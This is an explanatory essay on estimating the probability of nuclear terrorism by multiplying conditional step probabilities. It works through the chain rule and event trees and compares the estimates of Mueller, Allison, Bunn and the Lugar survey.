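# Multiplying step probabilities to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism

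## How a chain of steps becomes a probability

The most feared form of nuclear terrorism is the detonation of a nuclear bomb by a non-state group. No group has ever done this, but governments have spent billions of dollars to prevent it. Whether that is too much or too little depends partly on how likely such an attack is.

Analysts usually start estimating a risk by counting past events. British insurers, for example, charge young drivers more because accident records show that they crash more often. No nuclear terrorist detonations are on record, so any probability of one is a degree of belief, a number for how strongly somebody expects the event given what they know. Such numbers have to obey the laws of probability, but two careful people can obey those laws and still reach very different estimates. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, cite expert estimates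 from one in three billion to more than one in two, and mistakenly call both figures annual. The low figure, from the political scientist John Mueller, applies to a single attempt by a single group. The high figure, from Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, covers a decade.

One way to estimate the probability of nuclear terrorism is to split it into steps, each of which must happen for an attack to occur. In a scenario that Downes and Hobbs sketch, a group buys bomb material on the black market through contacts in Eastern Europe and ships it along drug-smuggling routes to a safe haven in the Middle East. (In most scenarios the material is highly enriched uranium, or HEU, uranium processed to a concentration usable in a bomb.) A team of scientists there builds a crude bomb, called an improvised nuclear device. The group then carries it to the capital of a nearby country and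 sets it off. In general terms, the group decides to try, gets material, builds a device and delivers it. Mueller calculated his odds by multiplying probabilities along a list like this. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, used the same method to estimate a risk of about 3 percent a year.

### The chain rule

The theorem behind the multiplication is the chain rule. For three events A, B and C,

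P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities. Each is the probability of an event given that certain other events have already happened. The rule holds for any events, however strongly or weakly they depend on one another.

Suppose a group has already decided to attempt a nuclear attack. In this invented example, it has a 0.2 probability of getting the material, a 0.5 probability of building a working device if it gets the material, and a 0.8 probability of delivering and detonating the device if it builds one. Multiplying the three gives a 0.08, or 8 percent, probability that the attack succeeds. Equivalently, of 1,000 such groups, 200 would get the material, 100 of those would build a device, and 80 of those would detonate it.

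Multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer if the probability of each later step is not conditional on success at the earlier ones. Of the original 1,000 groups, 100 built a device and 80 detonated one, so the unconditional probabilities of these steps are 0.1 and 0.08. Those figures are correct, but an analyst who multiplies 0.2 by 0.1 by 0.08 gets 0.0016, a fiftieth of the correct 0.08. The unconditional figures for the later steps already include the failures at the earlier ones, so the product counts the difficulty of getting material three times and the difficulty of building a device twice.

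A milder version of this mistake is easy to make. An expert asked whether terrorists could build a nuclear bomb may picture an ordinary terrorist group and answer "one chance in ten". But the chain should use the probability for a group that has already obtained the material, and such a group is probably richer and better organised than most. Using 0.1 instead of 0.5 cuts the result from 8 percent to 1.6 percent. Ignoring earlier steps can also make an estimate too high. If the theft of the material sets off a manhunt, the bomb becomes harder to deliver, so an estimate that ignores the theft will overstate the chance of delivery.

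The conditions make no difference when two steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). Two coin tosses are independent, for example, so the chance of two heads is a half times a half. The chain rule is not enough to establish whether the steps toward a nuclear bomb are independent, because that depends on facts about terrorists.

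### Event trees

Analysts often draw the calculation as an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later step, with a probability on every branch. In the example above, the tree starts with the group's attempt and splits into "gets material" (0.2) and "does not" (0.8). Each later branch has a probability conditional on everything before it. Multiplying along a path gives the probability of that path: 0.8 for no material, 0.1 for material but no device, 0.02 for a device that never goes off, and 0.08 for a detonation. These four probabilities add up to one, as they must. If several paths in a bigger tree end in a detonation, adding their probabilities gives the overall probability of a detonation.

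The method comes from nuclear engineering, where analysts in the early 1970s also had to estimate the probability of an event that had not happened. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and it needed a probability for a core meltdown. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to calculate probabilities for the innumerable chains of component failures in a reactor and aggregate them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the finished Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, in 1975. Part of the study used fault trees, which work backward from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Its first appendix, the NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees*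 (1975), covers event trees, which work forward from an event such as a loss of cooling water to everything that might follow.

The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the commission's website, recounts how critics attacked WASH-1400's calculations so hard that the commission set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and faulted the executive summary for hiding how uncertain its very low probabilities were. The commission disavowed that summary. Two months later, in 1979, an accident occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Small losses of coolant and mistakes by operators both played a part, and WASH-1400 had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The trees had therefore identified real weaknesses, even though the totals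 calculated from them deserved much less trust than the summary gave them.

Rasmussen's team had limited data, and analysts of terrorism have far less. Engineers can observe how often a given kind of component fails, and Downes and Hobbs point out that a fixed failure rate describes a machine part reasonably well. Nobody has a failure rate for terrorist bomb-builders, so the probabilities on the branches are degrees of belief.

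### Attempts, years and decades

The 8 percent in the example is the chance that one serious attempt by one group ends in a detonation. A government planning its budget is more likely to want the annual probability, the chance of at least one detonation anywhere in a year, which depends on how often groups try. With two independent attempts a year, each with an 8 percent chance of success, the annual probability is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 percent. With one attempt every ten years, it is under 1 percent.

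Moving from one year to several takes one more formula. If the probability of a detonation in any year, given none so far, is p, then the probability of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. By the chain rule, the probability of getting through n years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the probability of at least one detonation in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At 3 percent a year, the probability of an attack within ten years is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent. Adding 3 percent ten times gives 30 percent, which is close, but the error grows with p, and at 10 percent a year this method would make an attack within the decade certain. The formula also assumes that p stays the same from year to year, which is a strong assumption because terrorists and the people trying to stop them can change what they do.

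The units matter because experts state their estimates in different ones. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* lists several. The physicist Richard Garwin gave 10 to 20 percent a year for an attack on an American or European city, which works out to 65 to 89 percent over a decade. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, gave even odds within a decade. David Albright, a nuclear weapons analyst, gave less than 1 percent over ten years. Mueller's figure is per attempt, so converting it to a ten-year probability requires assuming a number of attempts. Even ten thousand attempts in a decade, at one in three billion each, would make the ten-year probability about one in 300,000, still far below the other estimates.

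### Estimates given whole

Garwin, Perry, Albright and Allison did not multiply step probabilities, at least not in public. Allison's 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism* argued that an attack was preventable, but inevitable on the path the world was then following. In a later article with the same main title, Allison (2018) recalls that referees pressed him to say how likely an attack was in the near term. He added his best judgment, which was that terrorists would "more likely than not" explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world within ten years. He then bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he put the odds for the following decade, to the end of 2024, at 51 percent or higher, based on his gut feeling. No attack occurred in that decade either.

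Allison's defence is that a coin weighted to land heads 51 percent of the time will often land tails, and two tails in a row come up about one time in four. This is correct, so two quiet decades do not refute his estimate, though they count somewhat against it. If Albright's figure were right, two quiet decades would be about 98 percent likely, so the record favours Albright's estimate over Allison's by a factor of roughly four. Allison also concedes that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy, and says his main point doesn't depend on whether the odds are 51 percent or 15, since the consequences would be devastating either way.

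The most widely quoted figure of this kind is the average answer to a survey. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in nonproliferation and national security. Eighty-five replied, including Allison. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005) gives the average answer for the risk of a nuclear attack within ten years as 29.2 percent and the median as 20 percent. For five years the figures were 16.4 and 10 percent. The two averages are consistent, since a 16.4 percent risk in each of two successive five-year periods comes to about 30 percent over ten years.

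The question covered any attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, including one by a state. In a separate question, 79 percent of the respondents said terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out such an attack. Because 79 percent is the share of respondents who held that view, and none of them may have put the probability of terrorist responsibility at that level, multiplying 29.2 percent by 0.79 does not give a valid 23 percent estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

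Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Few of the people who used it passed the warning on, according to Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They found 119 documents that cite the survey and class 105 of them as uncritical, though fifteen of those include some expression of doubt before using the numbers. Lugar also put the combined ten-year risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at "as much as 70%", while cautioning that the four risks are not independent and should not simply be compounded. (Compounding the averages gives 80 percent.) Booker and colleagues could not work out where the 70 came from. Although the figure covered all four kinds of attack, a news headline collected in the study's appendix (Baxter, Booker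 and Scouras, 2024) announced a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act.

The respondents also disagreed widely, which the average doesn't show. On the ten-year nuclear question, one person answered zero and four answered 100 percent. Thirteen of the 79 answers fell between 50 and 59 percent, compared with one in each neighbouring range, and Booker and colleagues infer that many respondents just wrote 50. If all thirteen did, they and the four who were certain of an attack account for almost half of the 29.2 percent average. Some of those who wrote 50 may have meant little more than "I don't know". Scouras notices something similar in the individual estimates, where gut judgments tend toward either 1 or 50 percent.

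Booker and colleagues call the respondents poor predictors because none of the attacks in the questionnaire had happened by the time they wrote. This seems too harsh on the nuclear question. Someone who gives an attack a 29 percent chance also gives a 71 percent chance that none will happen, and when the researchers combined the survey answers with the attack-free record, purely as an illustration, the ten-year average fell only to 23.2 percent. Their complaint about the missing reasoning is harder to answer, because Lugar did not publish how anyone reached a number. A respondent who wrote 5 percent and one who wrote 50 may have disagreed about the guards at storage sites, the skill of terrorist groups or how many of them are trying, and there is no way to find out which.

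## John Mueller's twenty barriers and odds of one in billions

Unlike Lugar's respondents, who gave numbers without reasons, Mueller, a professor at Ohio State University, listed his reasons. In a paper he presented at the University of Chicago in January 2008, he set out twenty things a terrorist group would have to get right to set off a nuclear bomb, and then multiplied the probabilities. He repeated the argument in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and at greater length in his book *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010), which spends one chapter on what the group would have to do and the next on its chances. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, his 2010 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, is the short version.

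Mueller calls the steps barriers. He writes that people who warn of a terrorist bomb argue that overcoming each barrier would be very difficult but "not impossible". He is willing to grant this, but argues that a group with a fair chance of overcoming any one barrier can still have almost no chance of getting past all twenty.

### From the uranium store to the target

Mueller considers the route that most experts think is most likely, in which the group steals HEU and builds its own bomb. The early barriers involve getting the uranium. He thinks an armed raid would almost certainly fail, because guards would resist and the chase would start immediately. The group therefore has to find a badly secured store and corrupt people who work there. These insiders must keep the secret, stay loyal through the theft and hand over real uranium of usable quality. They also have reason to refuse, because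 the terrorists would have every incentive to kill them afterward. The group must then carry the uranium across unfamiliar country and at least one border, probably with security forces in pursuit. Any smuggler it hires could earn more by turning the group in for the reward.

The next barriers concern building the device. The group needs a well-equipped workshop and must assemble a team of skilled scientists and technicians without their families, colleagues or the police wondering where they have gone. The team needs detailed blueprints, not general sketches, and must adapt them correctly without being able to test the result. The work could take months or more than a year, during which nobody can lose heart or talk, the police must not find the workshop, and local people must not become too curious about the strangers coming and going.

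The last barriers concern delivery. The finished bomb could weigh a ton or more. The group has to smuggle it into the target country, where a second team, also loyal and technically skilled, must be waiting. That team has to move the bomb to the target without attracting attention, and then the untested device has to work.

Most of these barriers depend on whether people stay loyal, keep quiet and avoid notice, and few are about physics. This matters for judging Mueller's evidence because the experts he relies on most are physicists discussing how hard it is to build a bomb.

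### The arithmetic

Mueller gives every barrier the same probability. If the group has a one in two chance at each, its chance of passing all twenty is ½ to the twentieth power, or 1 in 1,048,576. He says this assumption is deliberately and heavily biased in the terrorists' favour. He then assumes, "somewhat more realistically", a one in three chance at each barrier, which gives odds of 1 in 3,486,784,401. This is the source of the one in 3.5 billion figure. Lowering the chance at each barrier from a half to a third makes passing all twenty more than 3,300 times less likely.

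Repeated attempts improve the odds without making them high. If 100 groups each make one attempt, and all have the same independent chance of success, the formula for several years works equally well for several attempts:

| Chance at each barrier | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 in 3,486,784,401 | about 1 in 35 million |

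The right-hand column leaves out anything a later group might learn from an earlier group's failure.

Mueller presents the numbers tentatively, introducing the 50 percent with the words "for example", and nobody thinks that twenty such different barriers are equally hard. Giving them all the same value is not a serious weakness, though, because the result depends on how hard the typical barrier is. If terrorists had a 90 percent chance of overcoming each of ten barriers and a 28 percent chance of overcoming each of the other ten, their overall chance would still be about one in a million. For an attempt to have a 1 percent chance overall, the typical figure would have to be just under 80 percent. So someone who puts the odds at one in a million and someone who puts them at one in a hundred may disagree only about whether a typical barrier stops half of the groups that reach it or a fifth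 of them. No existing evidence about terrorists is precise enough to settle that.

### Why Mueller thinks even odds are generous

Mueller does not derive either figure from data. He argues that the barriers are hard, so one in two overstates the terrorists' chances. Well-qualified experts support him on the building stage. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, two senior physicists at the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, concluded that the task "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group" because the technical requirements in several fields were close to unfeasible. Stephen Younger, a former director of nuclear weapons research at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought it "far-fetched at best" that a terrorist group working in isolation could make a bomb. The physicist Richard Muller, who had seen bomb designs in detail, expected any bomb built by less than a top-level team to fizzle.

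Mueller also cites an earlier report in which five Los Alamos scientists list the skills a group would need and the accidents that could end the project, but they thought a group could deal with these problems "provided adequate provisions have been made". None of the judgments Mueller quotes comes with a probability. If Wirz and Egger are right, the building stage alone might stop nearly every group, and the other barriers hardly matter. But their paper doesn't help to establish the odds that an insider will talk or a neighbour will call the police, which would matter if they are wrong.

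For those barriers Mueller mostly relies on plausible stories about what could go wrong, but some of his own examples are evidence that a group could succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, set up and kept running a fairly extensive research facility. Al-Qaeda's leaders had stayed hidden in a remote region for nearly a decade when he wrote. Mueller reasonably answers that no police force was searching for stolen uranium while Aum was at work, and that al-Qaeda's leaders were producing little except propaganda. Still, the two cases suggest that a determined group may have a better than even chance of keeping a workshop or a hiding place secret, so one in two is not obviously generous at every barrier.

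### One route, and one attempt

The twenty barriers cover only the theft of HEU and the construction of a bomb from it. Mueller discusses other routes without assigning them probabilities. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, he argues that a state is unlikely to give terrorists a bomb because someone might trace the weapon back to it, or the terrorists might use it on a target the state did not approve, including the state itself. He doubts that any unguarded bombs exist for a group to steal or buy. Governments have strong reasons to guard their weapons, many of which have locks or devices that wreck the bomb if someone tampers with it. He expects that if a nuclear state such as Pakistan collapsed, its weapons would stay heavily guarded, locked and disassembled.

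He concludes that these routes are "even more problematic" than building a bomb, but he does not estimate their probability. This omission matters because the probability of a terrorist detonation is at least as high as the probability along its most likely route. If theft and construction had odds of one in 3.5 billion, then a one in ten million chance of obtaining and setting off a finished bomb would be about 350 times larger and would make up nearly the whole risk. Mueller's arguments make a gift or a stolen bomb seem unlikely, but it would take far stronger arguments to show that they are less likely than one in 3.5 billion.

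Mueller's article gives the odds "per attempt", but Downes and Hobbs treat them as annual odds, which would be right only if groups made exactly one serious attempt each year. They repeat the mistake in a blog post about their paper, where they also give Mueller's annual probability as 0.0000000003 percent. One in 3.5 billion is about 0.00000003 percent, a hundred times more. They seem to have put a percent sign after a plain probability.

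Mueller makes the units harder to follow by comparing his per-attempt odds with an annual probability from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Sunstein considered a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a nuclear or massive biological attack by terrorists, or 1 in 10,000 over ten years, and called such odds "not the most comforting". Mueller answers that people must stop worrying at some level, "just perhaps" at one in a million or one in three billion per attempt. At Mueller's one in a million, about ten attempts a year would produce the annual risk that Sunstein found uncomfortable. At one in 3.5 billion, it would take about 35,000 attempts a year.

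How often groups try is therefore a separate question, and Mueller thinks they rarely, if ever, do. The 9/11 Commission wrote that al-Qaeda had been trying to get nuclear weapons for at least ten years. Mueller replies that the only substantial evidence it gave was an alleged attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in about 1993. The story apparently came from a single defector, who had left after al-Qaeda caught him stealing $110,000 from it, and the man who supposedly made the purchase denied it. Mueller also cites the Norwegian researcher Anne Stenersen, who found files on an al-Qaeda computer showing that only $2,000 to $4,000 was set aside for research on weapons of mass destruction. This evidence would lower an annual probability, because fewer groups would be making the attempt, but it doesn't change the product of the twenty barriers.

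### Allison's reply

Allison (2009) answers Mueller in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, quoting only the milder result, "worse than one in a million". He says that Mueller's approach "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment", but his examples concern which barriers belong on the list and what Mueller assumes about them, rather than the multiplication. Allison also cites Bunn's estimate with approval, and Bunn multiplies step probabilities too.

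One of his objections is that a group would have to complete some of the steps before it could even begin trying to get the material, so for a group at that point those steps have a probability of 100 percent. This is correct as conditional probability, but it changes what counts as an attempt. Suppose that half of all groups fail to recruit a team. An analyst can count every group and include a 50 percent barrier for recruitment, or count only the groups that have a team and leave the barrier out. The second method doubles the probability of success per attempt and halves the number of attempts, so the annual probability stays the same. The objection would raise the annual risk only if Mueller had counted only the groups that have a team and still included the recruitment barrier, but Mueller does not estimate the number of attempts.

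Allison also says that some of the barriers are unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. If he is right, that barrier should be dropped from the calculation, because a group could succeed without the team. If the chance of clearing each barrier is one in two, each removal doubles the overall chance of success. Removing three would bring it to about one in 131,000. Allison would have to remove fourteen of the twenty to raise it above 1 percent.

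Allison's most damaging objection is to Mueller's assumption that the owners of the uranium would soon notice the theft. Allison says that in 18 documented cases of trafficking in HEU or plutonium, nobody had reported the seized material missing. (He also quotes Bunn, who says more cautiously that this was true of "nearly all" the stolen material that authorities had seized.) Many of Mueller's barriers depend on the alarm being raised, including the pursuit across country, the reward that tempts smugglers and the police search for the workshop. If nobody notices the theft, all of these barriers become easier to overcome together. If the chance of overcoming six of them rose from 50 to 80 percent, the odds of success would improve about seventeenfold, to one in 62,500. The objection shows that some of Mueller's probabilities are too low, but even with the three removals as well, the odds would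 be about one in 7,800, still well below the range that Allison believes in.

The record of thefts partly supports both men. By Allison's account, Mueller counted ten known thefts of HEU in ten years, totaling far less than a bomb needs, and conceded that others might have gone undiscovered. Allison responds with the case of Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian whom police in Georgia arrested in 2006 with 100 grams of HEU. Khinsagov was offering it as a sample and said he had kilograms more. His arrest shows that material leaks and that a seller can run into the police before finding a real buyer. Neither man's count would include thefts that nobody noticed, followed by sales that nobody intercepted.

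Allison also cites experts on building a bomb. Theodore Taylor, who designed both the smallest and the largest American atomic bombs, repeatedly said that building one was "very easy" for someone who had the material. Joe Biden, then a senator, asked the three main US weapons laboratories whether they could make a crude device from parts on the open market, and they did so without breaking any law. This is good evidence that parts are not the obstacle, but much weaker evidence that a terrorist group could build a bomb, because the laboratories employ some of the most experienced bomb designers in the world. A presidential commission on intelligence addressed terrorists' abilities more directly, reporting in 2005 that al-Qaeda was capable of making a crude device if it could get the material. Younger, Wirz and Egger disagree, and a reader who cannot judge the physics has no obvious way to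 choose between the two sides.

Delivery is the only stage for which both Mueller and Allison offer rates, drawn from ordinary smuggling. Mueller reports estimates that 35 to 70 percent of the cocaine sent from South America fails to arrive. Allison compares the cocaine reaching Mexico on its way to the United States with the amount that authorities seize, and gets a loss of 13 percent. These figures put the chance of getting through between 30 and 87 percent. One in two would be a fair guess for the whole journey, but Mueller splits the journey into several barriers. Three barriers at one in two each leave a one in eight chance of delivery, below the lowest cocaine figure of 30 percent. He could answer that governments would search much harder for a nuclear bomb than for drugs, though this again depends on somebody having raised the alarm. Mueller himself uses the cocaine figures to argue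 that drug traffickers can tolerate losing half their shipments, while terrorists with a single, very expensive bomb would find that risk unsettling. This might deter a group from trying, so it affects the likely number of attempts.

### Zimmerman and the price of a bomb

Peter Zimmerman, an emeritus professor of science and security at King's College London, argued with Mueller about the cost of a plot. He and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that a group could carry out the entire project for $10 million. Mueller thought this wildly low, because criminals who learned the plot's purpose could demand almost any price for their silence. He suggested that the bribes alone could easily cost ten times as much. This disagreement over one input to the calculation may not matter much for the richest groups. By Allison's account, Aum Shinrikyo had $1 billion in the bank, ten times Mueller's $100 million.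 Either figure would rule out an attempt by a group with a few million dollars.

Zimmerman returned to the dispute in a 2009 paper, "Do We Really Need to Worry?", which has a section headed "John Mueller: Pollyanna?". He answered that we do need to worry, particularly about a terrorist group detonating an improvised or stolen nuclear bomb. The paper appeared in the journal of the NATO-affiliated Centre of Excellence Defence Against Terrorism (COE-DAT), and the preface to that issue endorses his answer.

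### How much the odds matter

Allison also argues that the consequences of an attack would be so large that it makes relatively little difference to policy whether its likelihood is 1 percent or 20 percent. He thinks a bomb at noon in midtown Manhattan would kill the half a million people within half a mile of Times Square. Taking his death toll as given, a 1 percent chance means 5,000 expected deaths and a 20 percent chance means 100,000, and either would justify a large effort at prevention. This argument would make most of the dispute unimportant, but Mueller's figures are far below that range. At one in a million, the expected toll of an attempt is about half a death, and at one in 3.5 billion, it would take some 7,000 attempts to reach one expected death.

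Mueller accepts that efforts to reduce a small probability of catastrophe "may well be justified", and he does not conclude that governments should stop guarding uranium. But he thinks some dangers are unlikely enough to set aside, however terrible they would be. He gives the example of the British navy, whose submarines could kill millions of Americans at any time, though hardly any Americans worry about it.

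## Matthew Bunn's model and a risk of about 3 percent a year

Mueller calculated the odds that a single attempt would succeed. Two years before he presented that calculation, Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, estimated the yearly chance of a terrorist nuclear detonation somewhere in the world. His estimate depends on how many groups try and how often, as well as how likely each attempt is to succeed. Bunn also put numbers on four ways of getting a weapon or its material, while Mueller did so for only one.

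In some earlier models, every facility with bomb material had a fixed chance of theft, so twice as many facilities meant twice the risk. In others, the risk was proportional to the amount of material. Bunn thought it more realistic to start with the number of terrorist groups and the attempts they make. If only a few groups make only a few attempts, an extra facility adds to the risk mainly because it might be the badly guarded one that a group picks. In his view, a facility with enough material for a thousand bombs is little more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

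### The formula

In Bunn's model, an attempt begins when a group makes a serious effort to get a nuclear weapon or the material for one. The group can send outsiders to steal the material, get insiders to steal it, buy it on the black market from somebody who stole it, or persuade a state to supply it. A theft in which insiders help outsiders counts as an insider theft. Bunn separates these four routes because governments would need different policies to block each one.

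Every attempt follows exactly one route. To find the chance that an attempt gets the material, Bunn multiplies each route's share of attempts by its chance of success and adds the four products:

P(material) = (outsider share × outsider success) + (insider share × insider success) + (black-market share × black-market success) + (state share × state success).

This is the same as adding up paths in an event tree. The group must then turn what it has into a device that would explode, and after that it must decide to use the device, deliver it and set it off. By the chain rule,

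P(attempt succeeds) = P(material) × P(working device given material) × P(detonation given working device).

The expected number of attempts per year, A, is the number of groups multiplied by each group's yearly chance of making an attempt. If attempts are independent, the annual probability of at least one detonation is

1 − (1 − P(attempt succeeds))^A.

Bunn's full formula has separate probabilities for each group and each attempt. In his example he gives them all the same values, for simplicity:

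| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of groups willing to try and able to succeed | 2 |
| Chance that a given group makes an attempt in a year | 0.3 |
| Outsider theft: share of attempts | 0.2 |
| Outsider theft: chance of success | 0.2 |
| Insider theft: share of attempts | 0.3 |
| Insider theft: chance of success | 0.3 |
| Black market: share of attempts | 0.3 |
| Black market: chance of success | 0.2 |
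| State supply: share of attempts | 0.2 |
| State supply: chance of success | 0.05 |
| Working device, given the material | 0.4 |
| Delivery and detonation, given a working device | 0.7 |
| Cost of an attack | $4 trillion |

### Working through the example

The four routes contribute 0.04, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.01, so an attempt has a 0.20 chance of getting the material. (The sum printed in the article has 0.5 instead of 0.05 for the last success rate, but the total is right, so this is just a misprint.) Multiplying 0.20 by 0.4 and 0.7 gives 0.056, so about one attempt in 18 ends in a detonation.

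Two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, make an average of 0.6 attempts a year between them. The annual probability is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4 percent, and over ten years this comes to 29 percent. By coincidence, that is also the average answer in Lugar's survey.

The exponent of 0.6 is an expected number of attempts per year, not a count of actual attempts, so the formula is an approximation. Bunn assumes that a group makes at most one serious attempt a year, so a more exact method is to give each group a yearly chance of success of 0.3 × 0.056, or 0.0168, and then combine the two groups. The result is 3.3 percent instead of 3.4, so the approximation makes little difference.

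Mueller's figures leave out the number of attempts, so the fair comparison with Bunn is per attempt. Bunn's 0.056 is about 56,000 times Mueller's one in a million and almost 200 million times his one in 3.5 billion. The number of attempts can therefore explain very little of the gap between their estimates.

Bunn then multiplies the 29 percent probability of a nuclear terrorist attack in a decade by an estimated cost of $4 trillion, which covers the destruction and part of the economic and political damage that would follow around the world. The expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade, or more than $100 billion a year.

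### How many groups, and how often they try

Bunn calls his inputs "one plausible estimate". The evidence is best for the frequency of attempts, where he has something to count.

Bunn thinks there may have been no group both willing and able to attempt nuclear violence until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to form. For 2006 he counts one or two such groups, al-Qaeda with some of its offshoots and possibly some Chechen terrorists. The example uses two. An analyst could get a higher number by counting the more capable jihadi groups separately, but Bunn expects this would add little to the risk because the smaller groups would have so little chance of success.

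Bunn puts the number of known attempts at three to six over the previous fifteen years. If two groups were active for most of that time and no attempts went unnoticed, each group had a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year. His example uses 30 percent. At that rate, two groups would have made about nine attempts in fifteen years, three to six of them unnoticed. This is possible, since terrorists have good reason to hide such efforts, but it is an assumption. Using only the known attempts would give a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. Mueller, who doubts the story that al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan, would presumably count fewer attempts.

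Uncertainty about the number of groups has little effect on the estimated risk, because the formula uses only the total number of attempts. If a single group had made all the known attempts, its yearly rate would double and the estimate would stay the same.

### Stealing or buying the material

The evidence on theft is thinner. Bunn found no confirmed case in which terrorists attacked a nuclear site or shipment with the clear aim of stealing a weapon or the material to make one. He calls this "something of a puzzle", because some research reactors that run on HEU have only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Perhaps terrorists don't know which sites hold the material, or fear the manhunt that would follow an open assault, or don't yet feel ready to build a bomb.

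The nearest cases are ambiguous. Terrorists attacked an American nuclear weapons base in Germany in 1977, but its commander at the time believes that thieves would have brought a larger force. In November 2007, two armed teams attacked Pelindaba, a South African site with hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU. One team shot a worker, spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter and escaped. Bunn (2008) opened *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, with this raid, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether the attackers wanted the uranium. If they did not, the raid is evidence of how easily outsiders can get in, but not of how often terrorists will try.

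Insiders have stolen bomb material, but apparently never at the request of terrorists. Bunn's closest example is a Russian businessman who offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium for a foreign client. In a later paper, *Nuclear Terrorism: How Big is the Risk to Japan?* (2015), Bunn estimates how often thefts occur. He counts about 20 seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium in 25 years, during which roughly 300 facilities held such material. If each seizure came from a separate theft, that is about one theft for every 400 years that a facility operates. The rate is alarming, but it can't be used to determine whether a theft arranged by terrorists has a 30 percent or a 3 percent chance of success, because nobody knows how many would-be thieves failed or gave up. It also leaves out any theft that ended in a successful sale.

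The shares of attempts that Bunn assigns to each route fit the evidence poorly. He writes that outsider and insider theft are presumably uncommon choices for terrorists, yet in his example they make up half of all attempts. The black market, which he considers especially common and which both Aum and al-Qaeda tried, accounts for only 30 percent.

A purchase succeeds only if a seller has real material and the seller and the terrorists find each other and complete the deal. Sellers with real material plainly exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded eighteen seizures of HEU or plutonium when Bunn wrote, although he told the Senate in 2008 that three of the eighteen incidents then on its list looked like accidental losses. Finding a buyer seems to be much harder. None of the cases Bunn knew of in 2006 appeared to involve a genuine buyer, and he admits that a 20 percent chance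 of success may look too high, given how often swindlers have offered worthless goods as bomb material. He replies that police may never catch competent sellers who already have a buyer waiting, and that hand-held detectors will make buyers harder to cheat.

A later case, in Moldova in 2011, supports him a little. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) describes smugglers there who had a real buyer, from Sudan, and claimed to have nine kilograms of HEU for sale. Police believe the ringleader is still free. But none of the seizures on record, in Moldova or elsewhere, involved enough material for a bomb.

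Bunn gives a terrorist group that asks a state for a bomb only a 5 percent chance of getting one. His reasons are much the same as Mueller's, and he adds that retaliation for an attack would almost certainly remove the supplying government from power. He is less sure of his estimate that 20 percent of attempts to get a bomb would involve asking a state. He knows of no group that has made such a request, so the figure may be too high.

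Correcting this would raise his estimate. In the example, terrorists make a fifth of their attempts by approaching a state, the route least likely to work. If they divided those attempts proportionately among the other three routes, their chance of getting the material would rise from 20 to about 24 percent, and the ten-year risk would rise to 34 percent.

### Building and delivering the bomb

The probabilities for building and delivery together reduce the estimated risk by almost three-quarters, but Bunn gives little support for those numbers in the 2006 article. On building, he quotes a 1977 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, which concluded that a small group with no access to classified literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". This contradicts Wirz and Egger, who thought the task hardly feasible, but "could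 possibly" is as consistent with a probability of 0.1 or 0.7 as with 0.4.

Bunn's 2008 testimony includes evidence on both sides. He cites the same intelligence finding about al-Qaeda's abilities that Allison used against Mueller, but also reports that some senior al-Qaeda members seemed confused about basic nuclear facts, and that both al-Qaeda and Aum had run into difficulties despite ample money. According to Bunn, Malin and colleagues, al-Qaeda's programme got as far as testing conventional explosives in the Afghan desert, which suggests a serious effort that was still far from producing a weapon.

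On delivery, Bunn argues that the material for a bomb is small and hard to detect, and that smugglers will choose crossings without detectors. He compares relying on defences at the American border to a football team defending only at its own goal line, with a line thousands of kilometres long. This makes 0.7 believable for the journey, and it lies within the 30 to 87 percent range of the cocaine figures. But the 0.7 must also cover the chances that the group decides to use its bomb and that nobody finds the bomb after it arrives, which Bunn does not estimate separately.

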